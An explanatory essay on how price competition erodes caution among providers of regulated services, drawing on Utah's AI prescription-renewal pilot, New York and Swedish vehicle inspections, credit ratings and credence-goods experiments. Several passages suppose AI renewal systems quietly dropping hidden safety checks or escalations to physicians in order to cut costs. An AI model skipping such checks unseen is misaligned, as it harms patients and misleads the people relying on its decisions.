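# Price competition among AI service providers and the erosion of caution

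## What caution is in a regulated service and who bears its cost

Sellers of regulated services, such as prescribing drugs, inspecting vehicles or approving loans, are legally expected to turn some customers away, but competition for those customers gives them a reason not to. Doctors, pharmacies and garages have long faced this conflict. It now applies to AI systems too, because they began handling prescription requests in the US state of Utah in January 2026.

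Suppose a woman in Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and her prescription has no refills left. She asks the company Doctronic to renew it. Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 common medicines in the state under a temporary waiver of licensing rules. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. She proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system compares the label with a national database of prescriptions, then asks her what the drug is for, whether it still works, what else she takes and what has changed in her health. Her request may then be approved, refused or escalated to a physician.

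If her answers fit the guidelines, the AI approves the renewal and sends the prescription to her pharmacy. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks the prescription before it goes out. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) promises a decision within a few minutes and, in July, listed the renewal as free. By November the price was $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac.

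If the AI cannot match the patient's name to the bottle or read the prescription, it turns her away. Doctronic has then paid for the identity check it agreed to do and earned nothing. The patient has lost a few minutes, plus whatever time and money her next attempt takes. The wait for a new-patient appointment in Utah can be weeks or months, though a pharmacist may give her an emergency refill in the meantime.

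If something looks wrong, such as a dose that differs from the database or a sign of bleeding, the AI passes her to one of Doctronic's physicians. The main expense is the physician's time. Leite-Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Time optimization in primary care*, timed 100 renewal appointments with eight general practitioners in Portugal and found an average of 1 minute 55 seconds. At an assumed $120 an hour, two minutes of a physician's time cost about $4, which is the whole fee. A video visit with a Doctronic physician costs the patient $39 or an insurance copay. Although caution nearly always costs the patient something, the company bears the cost of the physician's time unless she pays for a visit. If she does, the company may even profit from being careful.

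A *provider* is any firm, person or AI agent that decides requests for a regulated service, such as Doctronic or the physician who takes over the hard cases. *Caution* means the refusals, checks, questions and escalations that a provider carries out before approving a request. *Escalation* means passing a case from an AI or a junior decider to a qualified human. Legion, a second company with Utah's permission, uses AI to renew psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, its system must escalate immediately if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

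*Leniency* here means only approving a request that the rules tell the provider to refuse or examine further. A provider that approves an easy case in ten seconds is not lenient. A *hidden check* is a safety step that the customer cannot tell was done or skipped. The woman on apixaban sees the questions on her screen, but she cannot see whether the software checked her other medicines for interactions. If Doctronic dropped that check, her renewal would look the same to her.

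### Why the law wants someone who can refuse

State and federal laws in the United States reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, partly because customers can be mistaken about their own interest, often through no fault of theirs. For *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) interviewed Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board. Smith said that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that a patient's history or situation has often changed after six months. A patient may have an ulcer and not know it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) added that patients who keep refilling without a reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

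The other reason is harm to third parties. A driver may be right that driving on worn brakes is worth the personal risk and still be the wrong person to decide, because worn brakes also endanger pedestrians. Needless antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread to people who never took the drug.

Some people doubt that the present gatekeepers are there for safety. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI, told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. That may well be true of some of the resistance, but it is more relevant to who should have the power to refuse than to whether anyone should. The bills legislators have based on Cicero's template would license AI medical services, so they would keep the power to refuse but change who may hold it.

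### What the customer wants and what the customer can see

Competition can wear down caution by two quite different routes, and almost everything later depends on keeping them apart.

Some customers want approval and can tell which providers give it, such as a driver whose car needs a $900 repair to pass inspection, or a man who wants a stimulant that his own doctor will not prescribe. These customers learn the outcome at once. If one provider refuses, they try the next, and they tell their friends which one said yes. They can see a provider's caution and want to get around it, so a provider loses their business by doing its job.

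Other customers want care but cannot see whether they got it. The woman on apixaban would like somebody to notice if her drug had become dangerous, and she might pay another dollar for that. But she cannot tell a $4 renewal with an interaction check from a $3 renewal without one, so she buys the cheaper renewal, and the careful provider cannot recover the cost of the check. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that customers cannot judge whether they need it or how good it is, even after buying it.

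A remedy that helps in one situation can backfire in the other. If a regulator published every provider's refusal rate, the woman could use the list to look for a careful provider, but the man who wants stimulants could use it to find the nearest one who rarely refuses. The same person can also be both kinds of customer, wanting a provider who pays attention on most days but mostly wanting one who will say yes on the night the pills run out.

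Providers compete on price. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, while Nolla Health, whose AI writes acne prescriptions in Utah, starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Providers also compete on speed, offering in minutes what otherwise takes weeks. They can also compete on leniency, meaning the chance that a request that should be refused is approved.

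Only competition on leniency is bad in itself. If a renewal is cheap and fast because the software is good or because nobody has to sit in a phone queue, everyone gains. But the provider may instead have cut its questions from eight to three. The customer sees the same price and time either way, so a provider can drift into leniency while believing it is competing on price or speed.

### The harm of a wrong refusal

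If apixaban is still the right drug for the woman and the provider says no, she may miss doses, which would raise her risk of a stroke. Medical Economics (2026) quoted a similar case in which someone runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get an appointment for three weeks and starts skipping doses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links missed medication to around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

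That figure covers every reason for missing a dose, so it is little help in estimating deaths from refusals alone. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, put the share due to friction in getting a prescription at about 30%. That would be 37,500 deaths a year, but his "friction" includes people who cannot afford the drug, and his company sells a remedy for it. Even a small fraction of that number would be a lot of deaths, and they are easy to overlook because no mistake is recorded when a renewal never happens.

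So a provider can be too cautious, and it helps to write down what "too" means. Let q be the probability, given what the provider knows, that a renewal is unsafe. Let A be the harm of a wrong approval and R the harm of a wrong refusal. Approving carries an expected harm of q × A, and refusing carries (1 − q) × R. Approval does less harm whenever

q < R / (A + R).

If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the provider should approve when the chance of danger is below 10% and refuse when it is above. A provider that refuses at 3% is hurting its patients, and a rival that pushes it towards 10% helps them. Erosion becomes a concern when the provider goes past 10% and approves at 15% or 20%, because it loses a customer when it refuses but bears none of the harm when a patient bleeds. Escalating a case takes a physician's time but gives a better estimate of the chance of danger.

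How cautious an AI provider seems also depends on what it is compared with, and ordinary prescription renewals can involve little review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with only a limited look at recent tests, and in most states a pharmacist may issue an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. The Office used this comparison to argue against requiring Doctronic to obtain either each patient's full medical record or a telehealth appointment. It reasoned that such a rule would shut out people who had no retrievable record and declined the appointment, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

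The argument is reasonable, but the Office concedes much against it. A pharmacist talks to the customer face to face and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Changes since the last visit also matter most for long-term medication, which is what Doctronic renews. For apixaban, the Office proposed a fixed set of questions before every refill about unusual bruising, other signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery. Any yes would send the case to a physician.

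### How one would notice erosion

The most direct measure of leniency is the approval rate among requests that the provider should have refused. The overall approval rate is a poor substitute because it also rises when a provider stops wrongly refusing people. To measure leniency directly, someone has to judge the cases independently or plant cases whose right answer is known. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They wanted more information on the rest, but a second physician usually judged the renewal appropriate, which left about 3% that neither reviewer endorsed. Any leniency would be in that 3%. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, which weakens the test.

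The escalation rate is easier to collect but harder to interpret. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a human, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, and physicians called 31% of the clinical escalations they reviewed "overly cautious." If that share holds for all escalations, the rate could fall from 28% to about 19% with no loss of safety. Below 19%, the provider would be dropping escalations that its own physicians supported. A low rate can also mean that the system lacks data that would prompt an escalation. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues concluded that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic), and noted that public materials do not show that Doctronic's AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

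Time to decision is ambiguous in the way already described. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists it as a measure of efficiency, so faster decisions count as an improvement. A drop in the time is reassuring if independent reviewers still agree with the decisions, and a warning if they no longer do.

Harm is the outcome that matters most, but it appears late and in small numbers. Doctronic has said that its results show no adverse events. Between January and September 2026, its AI completed fewer than 600 renewals out of 2,317 requests. Even with no harm in 600 independent cases, the true rate could be up to about 1 in 200 by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of cases), assuming someone noticed and reported every harm. At that rate, a million renewals would lead to about 5,000 harms.

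All four measures describe the level of caution at a given time, so a single measurement can't show erosion. To attribute erosion to competition, a study needs to compare the same measure before and after rivals arrive, or between markets with many rivals and markets with few.

AI providers make this urgent because an extra decision costs them very little, so the physician's two minutes are an obvious thing to cut. One settings change can also alter every decision at once, whereas a human profession would have to loosen one practitioner at a time. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Several sellers already have Utah's permission: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla Health and August AI. August AI had not yet begun renewing prescriptions when ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*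 (2026) appeared in October.

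## How customers who want approval pull providers towards leniency

If a garage fails a car at inspection because it needs a $900 repair, the driver can try another garage the same afternoon. So the first garage has to weigh the business it would lose by failing the car against the risk of passing it.

Refusing a customer costs the garage money only if he takes his business elsewhere. If he does, the garage loses V, the profit it could have expected from him in later years. The chance that he leaves is the *switching rate*, s, so a refusal costs s × V on average.

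Passing the car costs nothing unless the regulator finds out. If d is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, including income lost during a suspension, a wrong approval costs d × F on average. A garage that cares only about profit will pass the car when

s × V > d × F.

This is the *leniency condition*. Competition affects it mainly through s, because a customer with five garages nearby can leave more easily than a customer with one.

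In an invented example, a customer is worth $120 to a garage, the regulator detects one wrong approval in a thousand, and the penalty is $50,000, so the expected penalty for a wrong approval is $50. In a small town with few rivals, s is 0.2, so leniency earns the garage 0.2 × $120 = $24, and it refuses. In a city with many rivals, s is 0.8, so leniency earns $96, and the garage approves. The garage switches from refusing to approving when s rises above about 0.42.

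The city garage's owner need not be greedier, and the garage faces the same law. If the regulator doubled the chance of detection, the expected penalty would rise to $100 and the city garage would refuse again, though by a margin of only $4. A larger fine or a rule that made it harder for refused customers to shop around would also work.

### What the condition leaves out

The switching rate depends on what the rivals do as well as on how many there are. A driver gains nothing by leaving one strict garage for another, so ten strict garages on one street may all have a low s. If one of them turns lenient and customers find out, s rises for the other nine. If the regulator then closes the lenient garage, s falls again, and the remaining nine can be careful without losing as many customers. A penalty on one provider can therefore help its rivals stay cautious, even though their own d and F have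 not changed.

The condition also ignores reputation, and some evidence suggests that competition makes reputation matter more. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that firms that engaged in misconduct later did worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only for firms under competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. The article concludes that competition deters misconduct.

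That conclusion makes sense where customers dislike the misconduct and can leave because of it. But the driver with the failing car wants it to pass, so a garage known for passing any car will attract him. Among customers who want approval, a reputation for leniency can therefore be an asset, though it may still drive away other customers, or the regulator may hear of it.

Conscience is missing too. It needs more room, and the evidence on profit comes first.

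### Emissions tests in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28,001,355 vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, gas stations and dealers, to run the tests, and it sets the fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

Facilities that test cars earn much more from repairs than from the $11 test. One estimate put service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee at over $2,200 a year, and repair shops typically keep about half of such revenue as gross margin. Failing a car put that income at risk, because owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. A failure can also bring in repair work at once, but the owner is free to have the car retested elsewhere. Facilities that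 were too lenient, however, risked losing their licenses. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, which, along with consumer complaints, led it to revoke 66 licenses and suspend 109, or about one license revoked or suspended for every 40 audits.

To measure competition, Bennett and colleagues counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each facility, or about two city blocks. Facilities had an average of 1.6 such rivals. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after adjusting for mileage, make, model, age, neighborhood and year. Only 7% of cars failed, so 0.07 points is equivalent to about one in every hundred failures.

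Pass rates might be higher on crowded streets for other reasons, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbors. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 facilities that test only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and so have no customers to lose. If shared tricks explained the pattern, pass rates at these facilities should also have risen with the number of neighbors, but they did not.

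Comparing luxury cars with ordinary ones gives a more direct test of how customer switching affects leniency. Luxury car owners were less likely to change garages when alternatives were close by. Bennett and colleagues found that each extra rival raised the pass rate for ordinary cars by about 0.11 points but had no detectable effect on the rate for luxury cars. This suggests that garages were lenient with the customers they were most likely to lose.

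They also looked for signs of the cheating itself. A car's onboard computer stores fault codes, which a mechanic can erase before a test. Erasing them also resets several "readiness indicators," which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing codes worked better on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and left the newer cars' rate roughly unchanged.

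This is strong evidence that some garages were erasing codes to keep customers, though age by itself could explain part of the gap. The comparison is between all the older cars and all the newer ones, and older cars also fail more often and need more repairs, which gives a garage more reason to please their owners.

A drop in wrongful failures probably explains little of the higher pass rates. A garage with no rivals might fail sound cars to sell repairs, and competition might stop this, leaving everyone better off. But the effect appeared only in older cars, and a garage could cheat the owner of a 2003 car about as easily as the owner of a 1999 car. The data cannot show directly whether garages wrongly failed cars, because they contain test results but no independent check of each car.

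The study is also observational. Garages choose where to open, and they may choose streets where drivers look after their cars. The adjustments for neighborhood use only the first three digits of the ZIP code, which can cover a large area. Bennett and colleagues say that their results are not definitive proof of cause. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that accounts for the results for fleets, luxury cars and older cars together.

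Bennett and colleagues estimated that competition from nearby testing stations led to at least 39,000 extra passes in 28 million vehicle emissions tests over four years. Those passes do disproportionate damage because the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions. The first rival station had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until the fifth or sixth.

But nearby competition explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed by fraud. A garage with no rival within two blocks may still have many across town, and it may cheat for reasons unrelated to competition.

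### Why fixed fees did not help, and what new garages did

When all garages must charge the same fee for a test, none has to skip checks to afford a lower price. That would help a customer who wants a careful test but cannot tell whether he got one. But a driver whose car should fail wants a pass, and a garage that cannot offer him a discount can still attract him by passing the car. Bennett and colleagues argue that low fixed prices can push firms towards illegal ways of competing because they close off the legal ones.

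Every garage in the study had a fixed fee, so the study cannot show how much of the leniency came from the fees. Bennett and colleagues compared garages on either side of the line between the $27 and $11 zones and found no clear difference in how the garages responded to rivals. The level of the fee therefore seems not to have mattered much, as one would expect if the profit came from repairs.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 points at established garages and 0.29 points at garages in their first year. New garages had no loyal customers and could not attract any with low introductory prices. They may also have had little to lose, because 40% closed within a year and another 34% in the year after. Losing a license is a smaller penalty for a business that will probably close within two years, although a struggling garage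 is also less able to survive a fine.

In Bennett and colleagues' estimates, new garages loosened faster than established ones as rivals multiplied, but in most places they were not the more lenient group. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than that of established garages. They became more lenient only when they had five or more rivals within two blocks, and only about 6% of facilities did. These estimates support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that entrants lead the "race to the bottom."

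### Sweden without fixed fees or repairs

Sweden makes a good second test because its rules eliminate two possible causes of leniency. Inspection stations there set their own prices, and they may not repair cars or sell parts or fuel. A partly state-owned company had a monopoly until July 2010. When parliament opened the market, it expected lower prices and continued high standards of traffic safety, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). By August 2015 the number of stations had grown from about 190 to 422.

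Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, examined 22.5 million inspections from those five years and found that stations passed a larger share of cars when they faced more competition. An earlier version of the paper, in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), compared each station with itself over time and found that one more rival raised the pass rate by about 0.43 percentage points for a station with a typical number of rivals.

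The Swedish effect, 0.43 percentage points, is about five times as large as the effect in New York, but the two are close as a share of failing cars. Around 29% of Swedish cars failed, against 7% in New York, so the Swedish effect is about one failing car in 70. The similarity may be partly luck, because a "rival" in Sweden could be many miles away, while in New York it was nearby.

Stations may have opened in places where cars were improving anyway. To account for this, Habte and Holm used each municipality's population to predict how many rivals a station would have, and estimated the effect on pass rates from that prediction alone. The estimate barely changed, at 0.42 points. The method assumes that population affects pass rates only through the number of stations, which is doubtful if growing towns also attract people with newer cars.

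The Swedish result shows that leniency can grow without fixed fees or repair income. The prospect of next year's inspection fee may be enough. But some of the increase may not have been leniency. A car that fails must come back for a paid re-inspection, so a station with few rivals has some reason to fail too many cars. In the simple model that accompanies the study, this income raises failure rates and competition lowers them. The model doesn't specify the correct failure rate, so the same fall could mean that stations failed fewer dangerous cars or fewer sound ones.

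### What competition does to conscience

Suppose a garage owner dislikes passing unsafe cars and would give up C dollars to avoid passing one. He now approves only if

s × V > d × F + C.

In the invented city, where leniency earns $96 and the expected penalty is $50, he refuses if C is more than $46. Many people would give up $46 to keep a car with bad brakes off the road. But competition can also reduce C.

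In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) assumes that business owners behave more ethically when they are richer. If one firm cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices. Its rivals must match those prices, so their profits fall and they can no longer afford to refuse child labor. Some start hiring children too, and others go out of business. Shleifer applies similar reasoning to bribery, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial ventures of universities. He aims to show that competition can spread such conduct even if nobody has become greedier.

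Most of his examples concern lower costs, whereas the New York drivers wanted the misconduct itself. Carmakers that cheat on emissions are closer to his cases, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating among carmakers. The bribery example fits the garages best. When an importer bribes a customs officer to charge a lower tariff, both gain and neither has a reason to tell the police. The same is true of a driver and a garage that agree on a false pass, which helps explain why d is so low.

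A high switching rate also gives the owner an excuse to be lenient. If the driver will get his pass at another garage anyway, refusing him loses a customer without keeping the car off the road. The theory paper *Incentives and ethics* calls this the "replacement excuse" and notes that its logic is impeccable for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. In the invented city, if every rival is lenient, four out of five refusals achieve nothing. An owner who cares only about results would then value a refusal at a fifth of C, though the excuse would not sway an owner who refuses to sign any false certificate.

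Shleifer doubted the usual remedies. Customers may eventually punish bad conduct, but honest firms can go bankrupt first. Moral appeals work best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, and competition removes those profits. He expected little from regulation where the state is weak. Yet he thought competition would improve conduct in the long run, because it drives economic growth. Richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behavior, through law enforcement and in their own choices. He also argued that people's moral views become less tribal as they grow richer.

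This may be right about child labor over a century, but it is less reassuring for regulators who have to license garages this year. Pass rates rose with competition in both New York and Sweden, even though both are already rich and Sweden ranked third in the world for the rule of law in 2015. Growth may have kept the effect small, but we can't tell from either study because neither includes a poor country for comparison.

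### A third credit-rating agency

Credit ratings are a second case in which the paying customer wants a favorable answer. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. The company wants a high rating so it can borrow more cheaply. Investors want an accurate rating, but they read it for free.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the credit rating business when a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how Moody's and Standard & Poor's reacted.

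Firms' credit ratings were higher when the rating agency Fitch had a larger share of the market. When its share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher. Comparing each firm with itself over time reduced this to one in nine and weakened the statistical evidence.

Ratings also became worse at predicting which firms would default. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated risky ("speculative grade") were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe ("investment grade"). Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

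The switching rate is probably not the main explanation. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays, so a company cannot escape a bad rating by going to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn point to reputation instead. An agency stays accurate because a good reputation will earn it profits for years. If a new rival reduces those future profits, the reputation is worth less and the agency has less reason to protect it. This corresponds to a lower F in the leniency condition. Mistakes also take a long time to show, since many bonds have ten or even 20 years to run when first rated.

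This evidence is weaker than the evidence on vehicle inspections. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also adjusted for industry, so the dispute is over whether their adjustments went far enough. The failed replication casts real doubt on the claim that competition raised ratings, but it bears less directly on the claim that ratings became worse at predicting default.

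Studies of other kinds of ratings have found mixed effects from competition. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that the arrival of a second agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave government debt higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient to win business, and the agencies were less tempted to inflate ratings when regulators put more pressure on them.

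## How price competition cuts checks that customers cannot see

Unlike the driver with the failing car, the woman renewing her blood thinner wants a careful provider. Her provider may still become less careful, because she can compare providers' prices but not the checks they run.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each charge $5 a month to renew prescriptions with AI, and each customer makes one request a month. A physician's review costs $10 a case. Alder sends 20% of its cases to a physician, so reviews cost it $2 per customer. Birch sends 5%, which costs it 50 cents. The $1.50 difference is 30% of the fee. Birch can cut its price to $3.50 and still earn as much per customer as Alder earns at $5.

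Suppose also that Alder's extra reviews prevent one serious bleed a month for every 1,000 customers. Preventing a bleed then costs $1,500, which is good value if it keeps someone out of hospital. A customer who knew this would probably choose Alder. But the two services look the same on her screen, and nearly all of Birch's customers come to no harm, so she can compare only the prices, $5 and $3.50.

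Alder could advertise its reviews, but Birch could run much the same advertisement. Even published escalation rates would not show whether Birch is less careful, because its software might be better at recognizing safe cases. To find out, someone would have to examine the cases Birch no longer sends to a physician, and Birch saves money by not having them examined.

Birch saves an average of $1.50 on every customer, even if no refused customer ever switches. Once Birch lowers its price, Alder has to lose customers, accept a smaller profit or cut its own reviews. The leniency condition does not capture this pressure, because a garage gained from a wrong pass only if a refusal would have driven the customer away.

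### Why a careful provider cannot charge for care

Economists study this problem with a model of credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built it in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) to make sense of earlier studies' conflicting results. In the model, a customer knows that she has a problem but not whether it is minor or serious. The provider examines her and finds out, then gives her either a cheap treatment, which fixes only minor problems, or an expensive one, which fixes both kinds.

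After treatment, the customer can tell only whether her problem is gone. If it is, she may have received the right treatment or an expensive one she did not need (*overtreatment*). She may also have paid for the expensive treatment and received the cheap one (*overcharging*). She discovers a mistake only if her problem was serious and the provider gave her the cheap treatment (*undertreatment*).

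In a prescription renewal service, the cheap treatment would be an automatic approval and the expensive one would include a physician's review. The customer in the model always notices undertreatment, but a real patient whose provider skipped a drug interaction check will usually be fine and never find out.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) work through a version with four providers and four customers, and then run it with AI agents. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. The expensive treatment costs the provider 6 and the cheap one costs 2. Half of all problems are serious. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6, and a provider without customers gets nothing. Each provider posts a whole-number price for each treatment.

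Suppose nobody can check what the providers do, and they care only about money. Once a customer has committed herself, a provider earns most by giving her the cheap treatment and charging the higher of its two prices. She expects this, so at a price of p she expects to gain

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p.

A customer buys only if she expects to gain at least 1.6, so the highest whole-number price she will pay is 3. Providers accept this price because the cheap treatment costs them 2. They all charge 3 and give everyone the cheap treatment. Each customer gains 2 on average and each provider gains 1, so the four customers and four providers earn 12 in total.

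A careful provider cannot win customers by charging enough to cover its costs. Giving every customer the right treatment costs 4 on average, so at a price of 5 the provider would earn 1 and the customer would gain 5 instead of 2. But after she agrees to pay 5, the provider could give her the cheap treatment and earn 3. She cannot tell an honest offer from a dishonest one, so she expects to gain nothing at that price and goes to a rival that charges 3. Competition has therefore pushed the price below the cost of careful work, and a careful provider that matches it loses 1 on the average customer.

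A liability rule changes this by making the provider bear the cost when its service fails the customer. In the model, the rule is strict, and the provider must solve the problem. Treatment then costs 4 on average, and competition brings the price down to 5, the lowest whole number that leaves a profit. Each customer gains 5 and each provider gains 1, for a total of 24. This is 12 more than without the rule because, on average, two of the four customers have serious problems, which are now solved. Solving both is worth 20 and costs 8 more than giving those customers the cheap treatment.

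*Verifiability* has the same effect in theory. It means the customer can see which treatment she received, and the provider can charge only for that one, so she can work out the provider's incentives from its price list. If the cheap treatment is priced at 3 and the expensive one at 7, the provider earns 1 either way and has no reason to give her the wrong one. She pays 5 on average, and total income is again 24. If the expensive treatment were priced at 6, the provider would earn nothing on it, and she should expect the cheap one every time.

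Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that either liability or verifiability is enough to prevent fraud if all customers are alike and each must stay with the provider who examined her. The result holds whether there is one provider or many. Competition determines only who benefits, since a monopolist keeps the whole gain and rival providers pass it on to customers.

In this model, a monopolist whose work nobody could check would also give the cheap treatment, so competition is not the root cause of undertreatment. But competition does remove the profit that a conscientious provider could have spent on doing the job properly, much as Shleifer argued about child labor.

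In *Doing Less for More*, Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) give a reason to undertreat that the basic model leaves out, which is that a failed cheap treatment can bring in more business. A customer whose treatment fails can search for a new provider, but returning to the same one is easier. A dishonest provider can therefore use the cheap treatment as a "hook" and sell her the expensive one when she returns. In their model, making the market more honest can leave customers worse off, because they become more trusting and the remaining dishonest providers exploit that trust. Their analysis is theoretical and assumes fixed treatment prices, but it suggests that repeat business does not always reward good work.

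### What people did in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the model on 936 students who played for real money. The students traded in groups of four providers and four customers for 16 rounds, with the same costs and values as above. Providers could also earn 1.6 by not trading. The experiment had 16 versions of the market, one for each combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition being present or absent. In versions with reputation, customers could recognize providers they had used before. In versions with competition, customers saw all four providers' prices and chose among them. Without competition, the computer paired each customer with one provider at random.

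The table shows six of the versions. The last column gives the players' gains from trade as a share of the most they could have earned.

| Version | Customers who bought | Undertreatment of serious problems | Overcharging | Average price | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 45% | 53% | 88% | 7.1 | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 7.8 | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 6.4 | 16% |
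| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 7.1 | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 5.4 | 13% |
| Competition and liability | 99% | impossible | 70% | 5.4 | 92% |

Providers were more honest than the theory assumes. In the version with none of the four features, the theory predicted no trade, but 45% of customers bought, and about half of those with serious problems got the right treatment. Thirteen of the 48 providers gave every customer the cheap treatment, and about as many gave every customer the right one. Customers punished undertreatment to some extent, with only 32% buying in the round after it happened to them, compared with 57% after a treatment that worked.

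Liability helped by far the most, partly because the rules of the game made undertreatment impossible when it applied. A real liability rule depends on complaints and courts. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a patient may find it hard to prove she is still in pain, and that an outcome can also depend on what the patient does.

Verifiability barely helped. Providers almost never posted prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains evenly between a customer and an honest provider but earn the provider 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had opened their 2006 paper by advising readers to ask a mechanic to put the replaced parts in their trunk. After the experiment, they concluded that this was practically no help.

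Letting customers recognize providers made them more willing to buy and reduced overcharging, but did not reduce undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues suspect it made some customers too trusting. Each customer knew only her own history, so public reviews might have worked better.

Competition lowered prices by about a quarter and brought in more customers. The undertreatment rate rose from 53% to 73%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Dulleck and colleagues conclude that competition did not affect undertreatment. The test was weak, however, because it compared only six groups of players with twelve. When treatments were verifiable, the rate fell slightly with competition, from 60% to 53%.

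Providers who charged more for the expensive treatment were less likely to undertreat, and competition lowered that charge from 7.3 to 5.7. This fits the idea that price competition encourages undertreatment. Higher prices may have let providers afford to be honest, but honest providers may also have chosen to charge more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that competition fails to fix undertreatment than that competition makes it worse.

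Some customers seem to have suspected that a very low price meant poor work. With competition and no other safeguard, 68% of purchases went to a provider with the lowest price for the expensive treatment. That share rose to 90% when liability guaranteed a working treatment. If real patients are equally wary, Alder will keep some of its customers, though they will be guessing about the quality of its work.

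Competition and liability together came closest to the ideal, but providers earned only 1.2 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have made by staying out of the market. If the market were lasting, some would presumably leave until prices rose.

Competition can improve quality when customers always notice bad work. Dulleck and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which, in effect, every customer needed the expensive treatment, so a cheap one always failed and the customer knew it. Reputation improved quality in that market, and competition improved it further because providers treated customers well so they would come back.

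### Hospitals that competed on price

The English National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice, with different rules. In the first attempt, an "internal market" that began in 1991, public bodies that bought care for patients negotiated contracts with hospitals over price and quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) describes how the government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997.

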